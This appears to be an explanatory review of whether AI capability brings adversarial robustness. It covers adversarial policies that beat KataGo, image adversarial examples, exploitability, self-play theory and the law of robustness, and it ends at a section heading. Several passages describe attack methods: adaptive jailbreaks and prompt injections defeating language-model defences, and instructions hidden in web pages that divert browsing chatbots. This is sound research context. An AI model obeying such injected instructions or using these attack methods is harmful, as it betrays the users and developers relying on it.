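# Does greater AI capability bring adversarial robustness? Arguments and evidence from Go, chess and other domains

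## What capability and adversarial robustness mean, and how each is measured

Capability is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs on ordinary inputs or against ordinary opponents. Adversarial robustness is how well it performs when someone chooses its inputs, or plays against it, to make it fail. AI systems have grown far more capable over the past decade. Researchers have not settled whether this also makes them harder to defeat, and they hold three main positions.

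The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any human professional, but it is not adversarially robust. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built a program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The attacking program is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and on a public Go server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

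### Average case and worst case

Capability is average-case performance and adversarial robustness is worst-case performance, so testing on random inputs can estimate capability well while revealing almost nothing about robustness. Suppose an image classifier mislabels one input in 100,000, for an accuracy of 99.999%. A tester who draws 1,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. But an attacker who has found one of the failing inputs can submit it repeatedly, and the classifier will fail every time.

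Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a starker version. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so random testing can hardly tell it from a system that never fails. For image classifiers the difference between the two quantities comes down to one symbol:

average-case loss = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

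worst-case loss = E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], the maximum running over every x′ within a distance ε of x

Here f is the classifier, x is an ordinary image with correct label y, L is a penalty for error, and E is the average over ordinary images. A few hundred samples are often enough to estimate the average-case loss. The maximum usually can't be computed exactly because nobody can try every altered image, so researchers search for bad cases and report the worst they find. A successful attack therefore proves a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

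### Adversarial examples, where the problem got its name

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and it was usually too small for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one test, they altered a series of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich".

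Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise is a real example of the tester and the attacker described above. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right when the changes were chosen to fool it, even though those changes were about one sixteenth as large. Szegedy and colleagues described the failures as lying in "pockets" around each image that random sampling rarely hits. Many adversarial examples for one network also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so an attacker may not need access to the target system.

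Carlini and colleagues cite work on deliberate attacks on learning systems going back to 2004. The new finding in 2013 was how easily the best image classifiers could be fooled. The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists more than a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations since then.

In the digit experiments, the least accurate model was the hardest to fool. Two small neural networks mislabelled about 1.6% of ordinary test images, and an average pixel change of about 0.06 (on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1) was enough to reduce their accuracy to zero. A crude linear classifier mislabelled 20% of ordinary images, but reducing its accuracy to zero required a change of 0.14. I would not conclude much from a handful of small models and one set of digits, and the heavy penalty on large weights that made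 the linear classifier inaccurate may also have made it harder to fool. Carlini and colleagues later called robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", a claim that evidence from stronger systems can support or refute.

### Exploitability

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, game theory has an exact worst-case measure. The exploitability of a player is how much the best possible opponent gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play. In the form that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives, with simpler letters, a player with strategy σ has

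exploitability(σ) = max u(τ, σ) − v

where u(τ, σ) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy τ against σ, the maximum runs over every strategy τ open to the opponent, and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The τ that reaches the maximum is the best response to σ. Perfect play here means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone. The exploitability of a pair of strategies is zero only at such an equilibrium, as *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes.

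In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a tie, v is zero. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock in 40% of games, loses to scissors in 30% and ties the rest, gaining 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game on average. Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

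| Player's choices | Average score against a random opponent | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors one third each | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0 | Paper | 0.1 |
| Always rock | 0 | Paper | 1 |

All three players break even against a random opponent, so no number of these games would distinguish the perfect player from the hopeless one.

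Results of matches between serious programs can mislead in the same way. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a common learning method to train a program for Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. The program lost 0.72 points a game to a stronger program, but its exploitability was 2.39, slightly worse than the 2.37 of a random player.

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in Leduc poker because the game is small, but Go is too large, with roughly 10^172 possible positions. For Go, they instead train an attacker against one fixed opponent and use the attacker's winnings as a lower bound on that opponent's exploitability. The true value could be higher by an unknown amount.

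### What the attacker may see and do

A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. An attacker with unlimited powers would always win, since they could replace the picture of the panda with one of a cat or change the classifier's weights. Attacks on images are usually limited to changes within the distance ε. In Go, the rules of the game limit the adversary (the attacking side), which may only place stones or pass, like any other opponent of the victim.

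Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. A white-box attacker has the complete system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Wang and colleagues had an intermediate level of access, which they call gray-box. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights. They also assumed that the victim stays fixed and does not learn from its defeats, which is how most trained models run once released.

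Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because such secrets leak. They therefore distinguish a fixed attack, made before the defence existed, from an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a signal that shows which pixel changes raise the error most. A defence that scrambles this signal stops those attacks, but the classifier still fails on the same inputs, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them another way.

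The measured robustness of language models also depends on which attacks are used. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, which divert it from its user's task). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

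The same caution applies to adversarial training, the most common defence, in which developers train a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on images of digits, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to generate adversarial examples. Both groups reported fewer errors on ordinary test images. That is a gain in capability, and it doesn't show how the trained network would perform against a new attack. In Go, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the original attacker won 0% of its games against an adversarially trained KataGo, but won 92% after it was retrained.

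### Success rates and the cost of an attack

The most common measure of adversarial robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the victim fail in the way the attacker wants. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of these rates compare different quantities. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity under the same threat model, and if the person or system judging success is accurate. The number of attempts alone can outweigh all other differences. An attack that works on 5% of single attempts will work at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time, so a paper could honestly report either number as the success rate.

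Image researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still gets right under attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Testing with a single attack can overestimate robust accuracy. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, testing with either one alone gives 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image can break them all.

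Worst-case figures are also flawed, because they don't measure how hard a weakness is to find and so can give a nearly sound system the same score as a useless one. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) makes a similar point about images, noting that a defence that removes most but not all of the harmful changes around every picture scores 0%, the same as no defence.

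Tseng and colleagues measure a Go program's adversarial robustness by the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games against it while using no more computation per move than the program does. They often express this as a fraction of the computation used to train the program. For an even score, the fraction cannot exceed 100%, because an attacker could repeat the program's training and obtain an equal player. Experiments can only set an upper bound on the figure, because an untried attack may need less computation. Tseng and colleagues also judge robustness by whether a program makes game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid.

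Computation is a poor measure of attack effort where people are better attackers than automated methods, and Nasr and colleagues say that expert humans still routinely outdo automated methods against language models. The natural measure in such cases is expert hours to a break, the working time skilled people need before an attack succeeds. This measure is rough because the hours depend on who the experts are and what they already know, and they fall sharply once someone publishes a method.

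### Self-play, tree search and visits

KataGo, like most of the strongest Go programs, learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had played about 57 million such games. For any position, its neural network produces a set of probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. After each batch of games, training adjusts the move probabilities towards the moves that a deeper search preferred, and the estimate towards the actual results. The improved network then plays the next batch. This process tends to remove weaknesses that come up in the games, but a weakness that never comes up can survive millions of them.

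The deeper search is a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position to one it has not yet examined, has the network evaluate that position, and uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. It favours moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, the program generally plays the move it has explored most.

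KataGo's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move, and its strength rises steadily with that number. Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network plays like a weak professional with no search, ranks among the world's top 500 players with 8 visits, and is stronger than any human with more than 128. With 512 visits, they put it more than 600 rating points above the best human player. They reached these figures by chaining match results together, assuming that a player who beats a strong player will also beat weaker ones. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents but fails for their attacking program.

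### Capability and its proxies

Studies of capability and robustness often measure neither directly. They compare models by number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), amount of training data or training computation, because developers can count these. All three tend to rise with capability, but not always. Tseng and colleagues report that in 2023 KataGo's developers introduced networks with 18 blocks of layers that outplay the older 60-block networks when both use the same computation per move. Training computation is also an unreliable guide to capability, because design improvements made KataGo's training several orders of magnitude more efficient than that of earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo, which KataGo overtook.

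Benchmark scores and match ratings measure capability more directly, because they record performance. But a benchmark covers only its own questions, some of which may have been in the training data, and a rating depends on the pool of opponents. Results are even harder to interpret when several proxies change together. A newer language model may be larger than its predecessor and have had more training data and more training against known attacks, so a lower attack success rate does not by itself show which change was responsible.

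## Three answers and the case for each

Does an AI system become harder to defeat if developers make it more capable but do no separate work on its robustness? One answer is that it does, because the skill that wins ordinary games also removes the weaknesses an adversary would use. A second is that robustness requires separate work as well. Wang and colleagues concluded this from their attack on KataGo. A third is that robustness depends on whether defence improves faster than attack, because attackers use improving AI too.

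These answers overlap. A researcher could believe that an image classifier has to be large to be robust, and also that size alone won't make it robust. But the answers lead to different plans. If capability brings robustness, developers can wait for better models. Otherwise, they have to build defences, and keep improving them if attackers keep improving.

### Self-play and the unexploitable player

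The case that capability brings robustness starts with games, because a game program trains against an opponent that plays to win, which an image classifier ordinarily does not. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary strength in Go should therefore predict worst-case strength. They also expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits and taught the program to counter them.

A theorem about fictitious play supports this hope. G. W. Brown proposed this procedure in 1951 for solving two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At each step, both players treat the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as the opponent's strategy and play a best response to it (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014, *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*). Soon after Brown's proposal, Julia Robinson proved that in every game of this kind the frequencies approach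 a Nash equilibrium, so their exploitability falls towards zero.

Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors and both open with rock. Each then switches to paper, which beats everything the opponent has played, and keeps playing it until the opponent's record contains so much paper that scissors would do better against it. A longer run of scissors follows, then a still longer run of rock. The overall frequencies approach one third each, a mix that no opponent can exploit. Each best response is an attack on the opponent's whole record, so fictitious play includes something like adversarial training.

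*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extended the procedure to games with many moves. Its exact version keeps the guarantee, and a second version approximates the exact one by machine learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) then used neural networks. One network learned a best response to the other players' past behaviour, and another learned to imitate the average of the program's own past responses. In Leduc poker the program reached an exploitability of 0.06, whereas common reinforcement learning methods diverged. Larger networks came closer to equilibrium than smaller ones, as one would expect if capability brings robustness.

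The argument assumes that real self-play is close enough to the ideal kind, but the theorem covers the average of all past play, not the latest version. In rock-paper-scissors self-play, each player repeats one throw for a run of rounds before switching, and even after a million rounds an opponent who knew the current throw could win every time. This is less of a problem in Go, because both players see the whole board and a perfect player has no need to randomise. Even so, KataGo trains against its current self, not an average of its past selves. Keeping a record of older play can matter a great deal. When Heinrich and Silver stored only a recent window of their program's own behaviour, training diverged.

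The theorem also gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes. Robinson's proof implies that after t steps the remaining exploitability is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of strategies open to the two players. A strategy here means a complete plan for every position that could arise. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of distinct strategies in tic-tac-toe above 10^567. With that many strategies, the exponent is so close to zero that the bound barely falls over any feasible number of steps.

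Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was much faster, of order t^(−1/2), in every game. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample, but it depends on how the players choose between equally good moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives one in which no such ties occur after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs games in which the exponent is as small as one likes. In one of them, with 76 moves per player, exploitability falls as t^(−1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many in rock-paper-scissors. Go may behave nothing like these specially built games, but a guarantee about the long run doesn't limit how exploitable a program can be after 57 million games.

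### Loops of players who beat one another

The case for self-play would depend less on theory if weaker players could rarely beat strong ones. A game is transitive if A beating B and B beating C means that A also beats C, which isn't true of rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games people enjoy become more transitive as skill rises, and they compare such a game to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how much strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again towards perfect play. If KataGo is near the upper tip, only a few strong players should be able to beat it.

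Czarnecki and colleagues prove only the part about the broad middle. In Go, two players can use their early stones to signal which strategy each is following and still have enough of the game left for either to win. One can therefore choose the winner for every pair of signals freely and so construct loops of strategies, which in Go can be at least 2^1000 strategies long. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that the loops shrink near the tip, and they tested this on nine games, including Go on a 3 × 3 board. For most of the games they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed, and added some that tried to lose. Looping was greatest among players of middling strength and small among the best.

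*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, played between people online. It also reports a loop among successive versions of a Xiangqi program trained in the style of AlphaZero, the self-play method that KataGo's training is based on.

The weak point is the choice of players. Search programs with different random seeds try to play well in general, as do people on a game server. An adversarial policy does not, so a sample without one can't show how strong players fare against it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) had already described this problem. In a pool that contains only rock and paper, rock looks worthless until someone adds scissors. A player that seems inferior may likewise belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves mention that people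 found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2.

Even a spinning-top shape would not protect an individual player from losing to a weaker one. To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies into clusters. The first contains the strategies that an equilibrium player would mix, the second contains those that an equilibrium player would mix if the first cluster were unavailable, and so on. They prove that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one, but a single strategy can still lose to one from a later cluster. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw, torn paper, that beat rock but lost to paper and scissors, it would be a bad throw and fall into the second cluster. It would still beat rock, which is in the first cluster, every time. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Go, where their attacker beats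 KataGo but loses to amateurs.

### The universal law of robustness

A different argument for capability comes from the size of models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which closely fits noisy data can be smooth only if it is very large. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If L is 2, moving the input by a distance of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. A small L therefore limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change. In simplified form, the law is

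L ≥ c √(nd/p)

where

- n is the number of training examples
- d is the number of dimensions of each input, which for an image is the number of pixels
- p is the number of parameters in the model
- c depends on how noisy the labels are and how far the model's training error falls below the noise, and also absorbs some logarithmic factors.

The standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so nd is 60,000 × 784 = 47,040,000.

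| Parameters p | nd/p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per image) | 784 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 6.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 47,040,000 | 1 | 1 |

In classical theory, a model needs about one parameter per example to fit the data at all. Under the law, a smooth fit needs about d times as many (here d = 784). Between these two sizes, quadrupling the parameters halves the smallest possible L.

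The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many natural high-dimensional input distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. If the n labels are random, each +1 or −1, any single function with Lipschitz constant L matches all of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of those to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

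Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who had trained digit classifiers of different sizes against attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Both parameter counts are well below 47 million, but images of digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 free pixels would allow. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people had trained for robustness on it had 100 million to 1 billion. Perhaps robust ImageNet classifiers did not exist because nobody had built one large enough. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison "highly speculative".

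The law gives a lower bound on L, so a network must be large to be smooth, but a large network can still be steep. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a smooth fit rather than a jagged one. Size is also only a proxy for capability. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. It does apply to a small model trained to imitate a large one, unless the large one is exponentially bigger.

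The assumption of isoperimetry matters less than it first seemed, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version of the law without it. The constants are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to calculate a threshold. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) works them out and finds a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. That reduces the 28 in the first row to roughly 0.05 at best, which is too low to rule out any useful classifier. The law is therefore more useful for understanding how smoothness can scale with size than for working out how large a particular model has to be.

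### Seeing through tricks

Another, informal argument for capability applies most naturally to language models. Many attacks are tricks that present a harmful request as harmless, or an attacker's instruction as the user's. Falling for a trick is a failure of understanding, so a model that better understands who is speaking to it, what they want and what its developers would approve of should fall for fewer of them. Similarly, an experienced bank clerk spots more forged cheques than a new one, without having to be taught each forgery separately.

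The argument assumes that a failure under attack is a failure of understanding. But Szegedy and colleagues' imperceptibly altered photographs contained no deception that a wiser network could have noticed. A model may also have the knowledge to resist a trick without using it. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports tests in which language models answered questions and were then pressed to change their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both accurate and resistant, giving the right answer 95.3% of the time and resisting wrong suggestions at the same rate. But SmolLM3-3B, a small model that got 68.5% right, gave up all its correct answers when given an explicit wrong suggestion. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less accurate, at 67.7%, yet scored 58.1% for robustness to pressure, while SmolLM3-3B scored zero. A wrong suggestion is a mild test compared with an optimised attack, and these models differ in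 much besides accuracy.

### What ordinary training leaves alone

The first argument that capability is not enough is that developers train a system to do well on average, and rare events barely affect an average. A Go program might throw away a certain win in a position that comes up in one self-play game in a billion. Correcting the mistake would raise the program's win rate by only a billionth, and there is about a 94% chance that 57 million training games would never include the position.

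This reasoning assumes that what a system learns from common cases doesn't carry over to rare ones, but often it does. A child who has learned to add can add two numbers that nobody has added before, and a Go program that had learned the general rule for when a group of stones is safe would apply it correctly to shapes it had never seen. Only experiments can show whether a program learns the general rule or a shortcut that works on nearly all the positions it has seen in training.

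Self-play adds another difficulty because the program generates its own training games. If the network wrongly rates some kind of group as safe, neither copy of the program attacks it, and the games never include the capture that would correct the rating. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this is the likely origin of the weakness in Go programs, because a program whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may stop exploring and settle into a local equilibrium.

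Balduzzi and colleagues describe another way self-play can fail, in which the program keeps changing without getting better. Self-play assumes that a version which beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones. They give a simple game in which this is false. Each player is a point in a disc of radius 1, and a player at (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against an opponent at (w₁, w₂). If the first player is at (1, 0), the best response is (0, −1), the best response to that is (−1, 0), and the next is (0, 1). Each version beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, but the fourth loses to the first by the same margin, and the fifth is identical to the first.

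Few games are as cyclic as the disc game. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part, in which each player has a rating and the higher-rated player wins, and a cyclic part like the disc game. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go describe only the transitive part. The harm the cyclic part does in practice depends on its size and on whether it persists among strong players.

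New abilities can also create new ways to attack a system. A chatbot that browses the web can be diverted by an instruction hidden in a page, which can't happen if it answers only from what it learned in training. A model that understands a rare language can comply with a harmful request in that language, where a weaker model would have produced nonsense. A successful attack can also do more damage if the system can send messages or run programs than if it can only talk. This argument assumes that safeguards lag behind new abilities, which a careful developer might be able to prevent.

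### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Ordinary training neglects robustness, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that training for accuracy can also work directly against it. They prove this for an invented classification task. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier sees d + 1 numbers. The example below uses d = 10,000.

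1. The first number, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%. A classifier that looks only at x₁ is therefore 95% accurate.
2. Each of the other 10,000 numbers follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, here 0.03. On its own such a number is almost useless, since its sign matches the label about 51% of the time.
3. Their average is a different matter. Averaging shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean of 0.03 lies three standard deviations from zero and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average.
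4. An attacker may change every number by up to 2η, which is 0.06. Shifting all the weak numbers against the label moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects x₁, which is still close to +1 or −1.

So the classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without an attack, while the accuracy of the one that uses the average falls from 99.9% to 0.1% under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. That limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy, and 1.9% for one with 99.9%.

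The 19% figure comes from the cases where the two kinds of evidence disagree. On ordinary inputs, these are mainly the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. A classifier with a 1% error rate can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of those, since each one is an error. The attack creates the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where x₁ is right. Because the two situations look the same in the input, the classifier again follows x₁ at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. More data doesn't help, because the conflict is part of the task itself.

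Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images raised ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly for digits, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. The invented task is one possible explanation for the loss. In that task, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, and critics doubt that this is true of photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured how far apart the classes lie in standard image collections and concluded that the trade-off there is "not intrinsic", so better training methods might remove it.

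*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. In the example above, the shift leaves 10,000 weak numbers pointing to one class and x₁ to the other. Inputs with that pattern almost always belong to the class the weak numbers indicate, so the classifier is giving the best possible answer for the input it sees. An altered picture of a panda that still looks like a panda is different, because the correct answer is still "panda".

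Go gives even less reason to expect a conflict. Tseng and colleagues write that Go has no fundamental trade-off, since the game is already adversarial and zero-sum. The trade-off in the invented task depends on evidence that the attacker can falsify, whereas a Go program sees the whole board, the adversary's stones are really there, and every position has a correct result under perfect play. The best move against an ordinary opponent may differ from the best move against a perfect one, but a player who always made perfect moves would be both extremely strong and impossible to exploit. A network of limited size might still have to give up some ordinary strength to learn about rare positions. Tseng and colleagues accepted such a loss in one of their defences, training on a larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's developer had. This trade-off comes from limited resources, though, so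 a larger network or longer training could reduce it.

### Attackers who share the progress

The other two answers concern what happens to a system as it improves, and assume that the attacker stays the same. The remaining answer is that attackers can improve too, because the methods that produce better systems are often public. Wang and colleagues, for example, built their attacking program on top of KataGo, so the design improvements that had made KataGo efficient to train also reduced the compute needed to attack it.

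If this is typical, whether newer systems are more robust depends on the attacker. A new model may resist every attack that worked on its predecessor and still be attacked successfully more often in use, because attackers now have better models to help them. The reverse can happen too. Attackers need only one weakness, and they can choose their attack after the defence is in place. Defenders, however, have full access to the system. They can use AI to search for weaknesses before release, repair the system when an attack becomes known, and limit how many attempts a user gets. It is not possible to tell from general reasoning which side gains more from a given advance, and the balance may differ between Go, image classifiers and language models.

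This answer assumes that attackers are limited by their capability. If a weakness is simple enough for a person to learn and exploit repeatedly, as people have done against Go programs, a better attacking model adds little. The answer also assumes that attackers get the same progress at about the same time, but a developer may keep its strongest model to itself for months and use it for defence. Finally, it assumes that there is always another weakness to find. A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly can't lose to anyone, however capable. Greater capability would bring robustness to systems that approached perfection in this sense, but far more complicated systems may never get close.

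### What would decide between the answers

Each answer makes different predictions about the same questions of fact.

| Question | If capability brings robustness | If capability is not enough | If it depends on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does superhuman skill remove cheap exploits? | Yes. Beating the system costs about as much as building its equal | No. Cheap exploits survive | Exploits get dearer, then cheaper again as attack methods improve |
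| Does size help without adversarial training? | Yes, even against new attacks | Little, or only against old attacks | Yes against the same attacker, not against one that has grown as well |
| Does more time to reason help? | Yes, steadily | Only where the system can recognise the danger by thinking longer | It depends on what the attacker can spend in reply |
| Do attackers keep pace? | It hardly matters once few weaknesses remain | It hardly matters while weak attackers can still win | This decides the outcome |
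| What explains gains in deployed systems? | General capability | Targeted work on defences | Either one, for as long as attackers lag behind |

Some results will support more than one answer, depending on how researchers measure robustness. Suppose a new program takes ten times as much computation to break as the old one, but took a hundred times as much to train. It is ten times as robust in absolute terms. But Tseng and colleagues often measure the computation needed for an attack as a fraction of the computation used to train the program, and that fraction has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The result is progress if the concern is attackers with fixed computing resources, but not if attackers' resources are expected to grow as fast as developers'.

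## How superhuman Go programs were beaten

Go is the best test of whether superhuman skill removes easy exploits. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and Go programs have become much stronger since. Several groups have looked for ways to beat such programs, and Wang and colleagues found one that people can use without a computer's help.

### The rules that matter

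Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board with 19 × 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it, so capturing one large group can decide a game. Players call a group dead if it cannot escape capture, even while it is still on the board.

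A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores the points its stones occupy plus the empty areas that only its own stones border. White also gets a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in the experiments on KataGo. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs can't negotiate, so computer matches usually count almost every stone left on the board as alive. One stray black stone in a large white area can then stop White from scoring all the empty points around it, because those points border both colours.

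### Earlier attacks

Researchers first trained attackers against one particular opponent in contests between simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave, who later managed the Go project, and his co-authors attacked programs that controlled the robots in games such as a penalty shoot-out. The victims had learned by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps but were still below human level. Wang and colleagues also note that an attacker could often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. The result therefore provides little evidence about highly capable systems.

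Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of adversarial examples to Go in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that made no difference to who was winning, and looked for cases where a program then made a serious mistake. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check whether the stones were meaningless and the response was a mistake. Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless.

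The table gives the share of games in which a single added stone was enough to mislead a program's neural network, playing without search. Only errors of at least 70 percentage points in the chance of winning count.

| Program | Chose a losing move | Misjudged who was winning |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo (strongest) | 55% | 86% |
| Leela Zero | 75% | 70% |
| ELF OpenGo | 77% | 65% |
| CGI (about equal to ELF OpenGo) | 75% | 100% |

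Of the four programs, KataGo was the hardest to mislead about its next move, as one would expect if capability brings robustness. But it was easier than two weaker programs to mislead about who was winning. Four programs are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

More search made KataGo less vulnerable to added stones. In a test on 19 games, with a slightly lower threshold for what counted as an error, adding one stone made KataGo choose a losing move in 79% of games at 25 search visits and 21% at 50. With two added stones, the figures were 100% and 68%.

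Wang and colleagues object that no real opponent could carry out this attack. The two-stone version adds a stone of each colour, so the attacker chooses a move for the victim. An attacker with that power could make the victim resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a game towards the positions they found.

Timbers and colleagues beat a strong program in whole games by training an attacker against a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. It is uncertain whether the replica was superhuman. It had never played a person or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from several chains of match results. Their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly better than any human.

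In an early version of the work, the attacker won by exploiting the scoring. The replica passed when the board was nearly full, and computer rules gave the attacker the win. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the game to the replica. The more the replica searched, the longer the attacker took to find the exploit. In chess, the same method beat a version of AlphaZero saved early in training but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won against the later versions.

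### Training an attacker against KataGo

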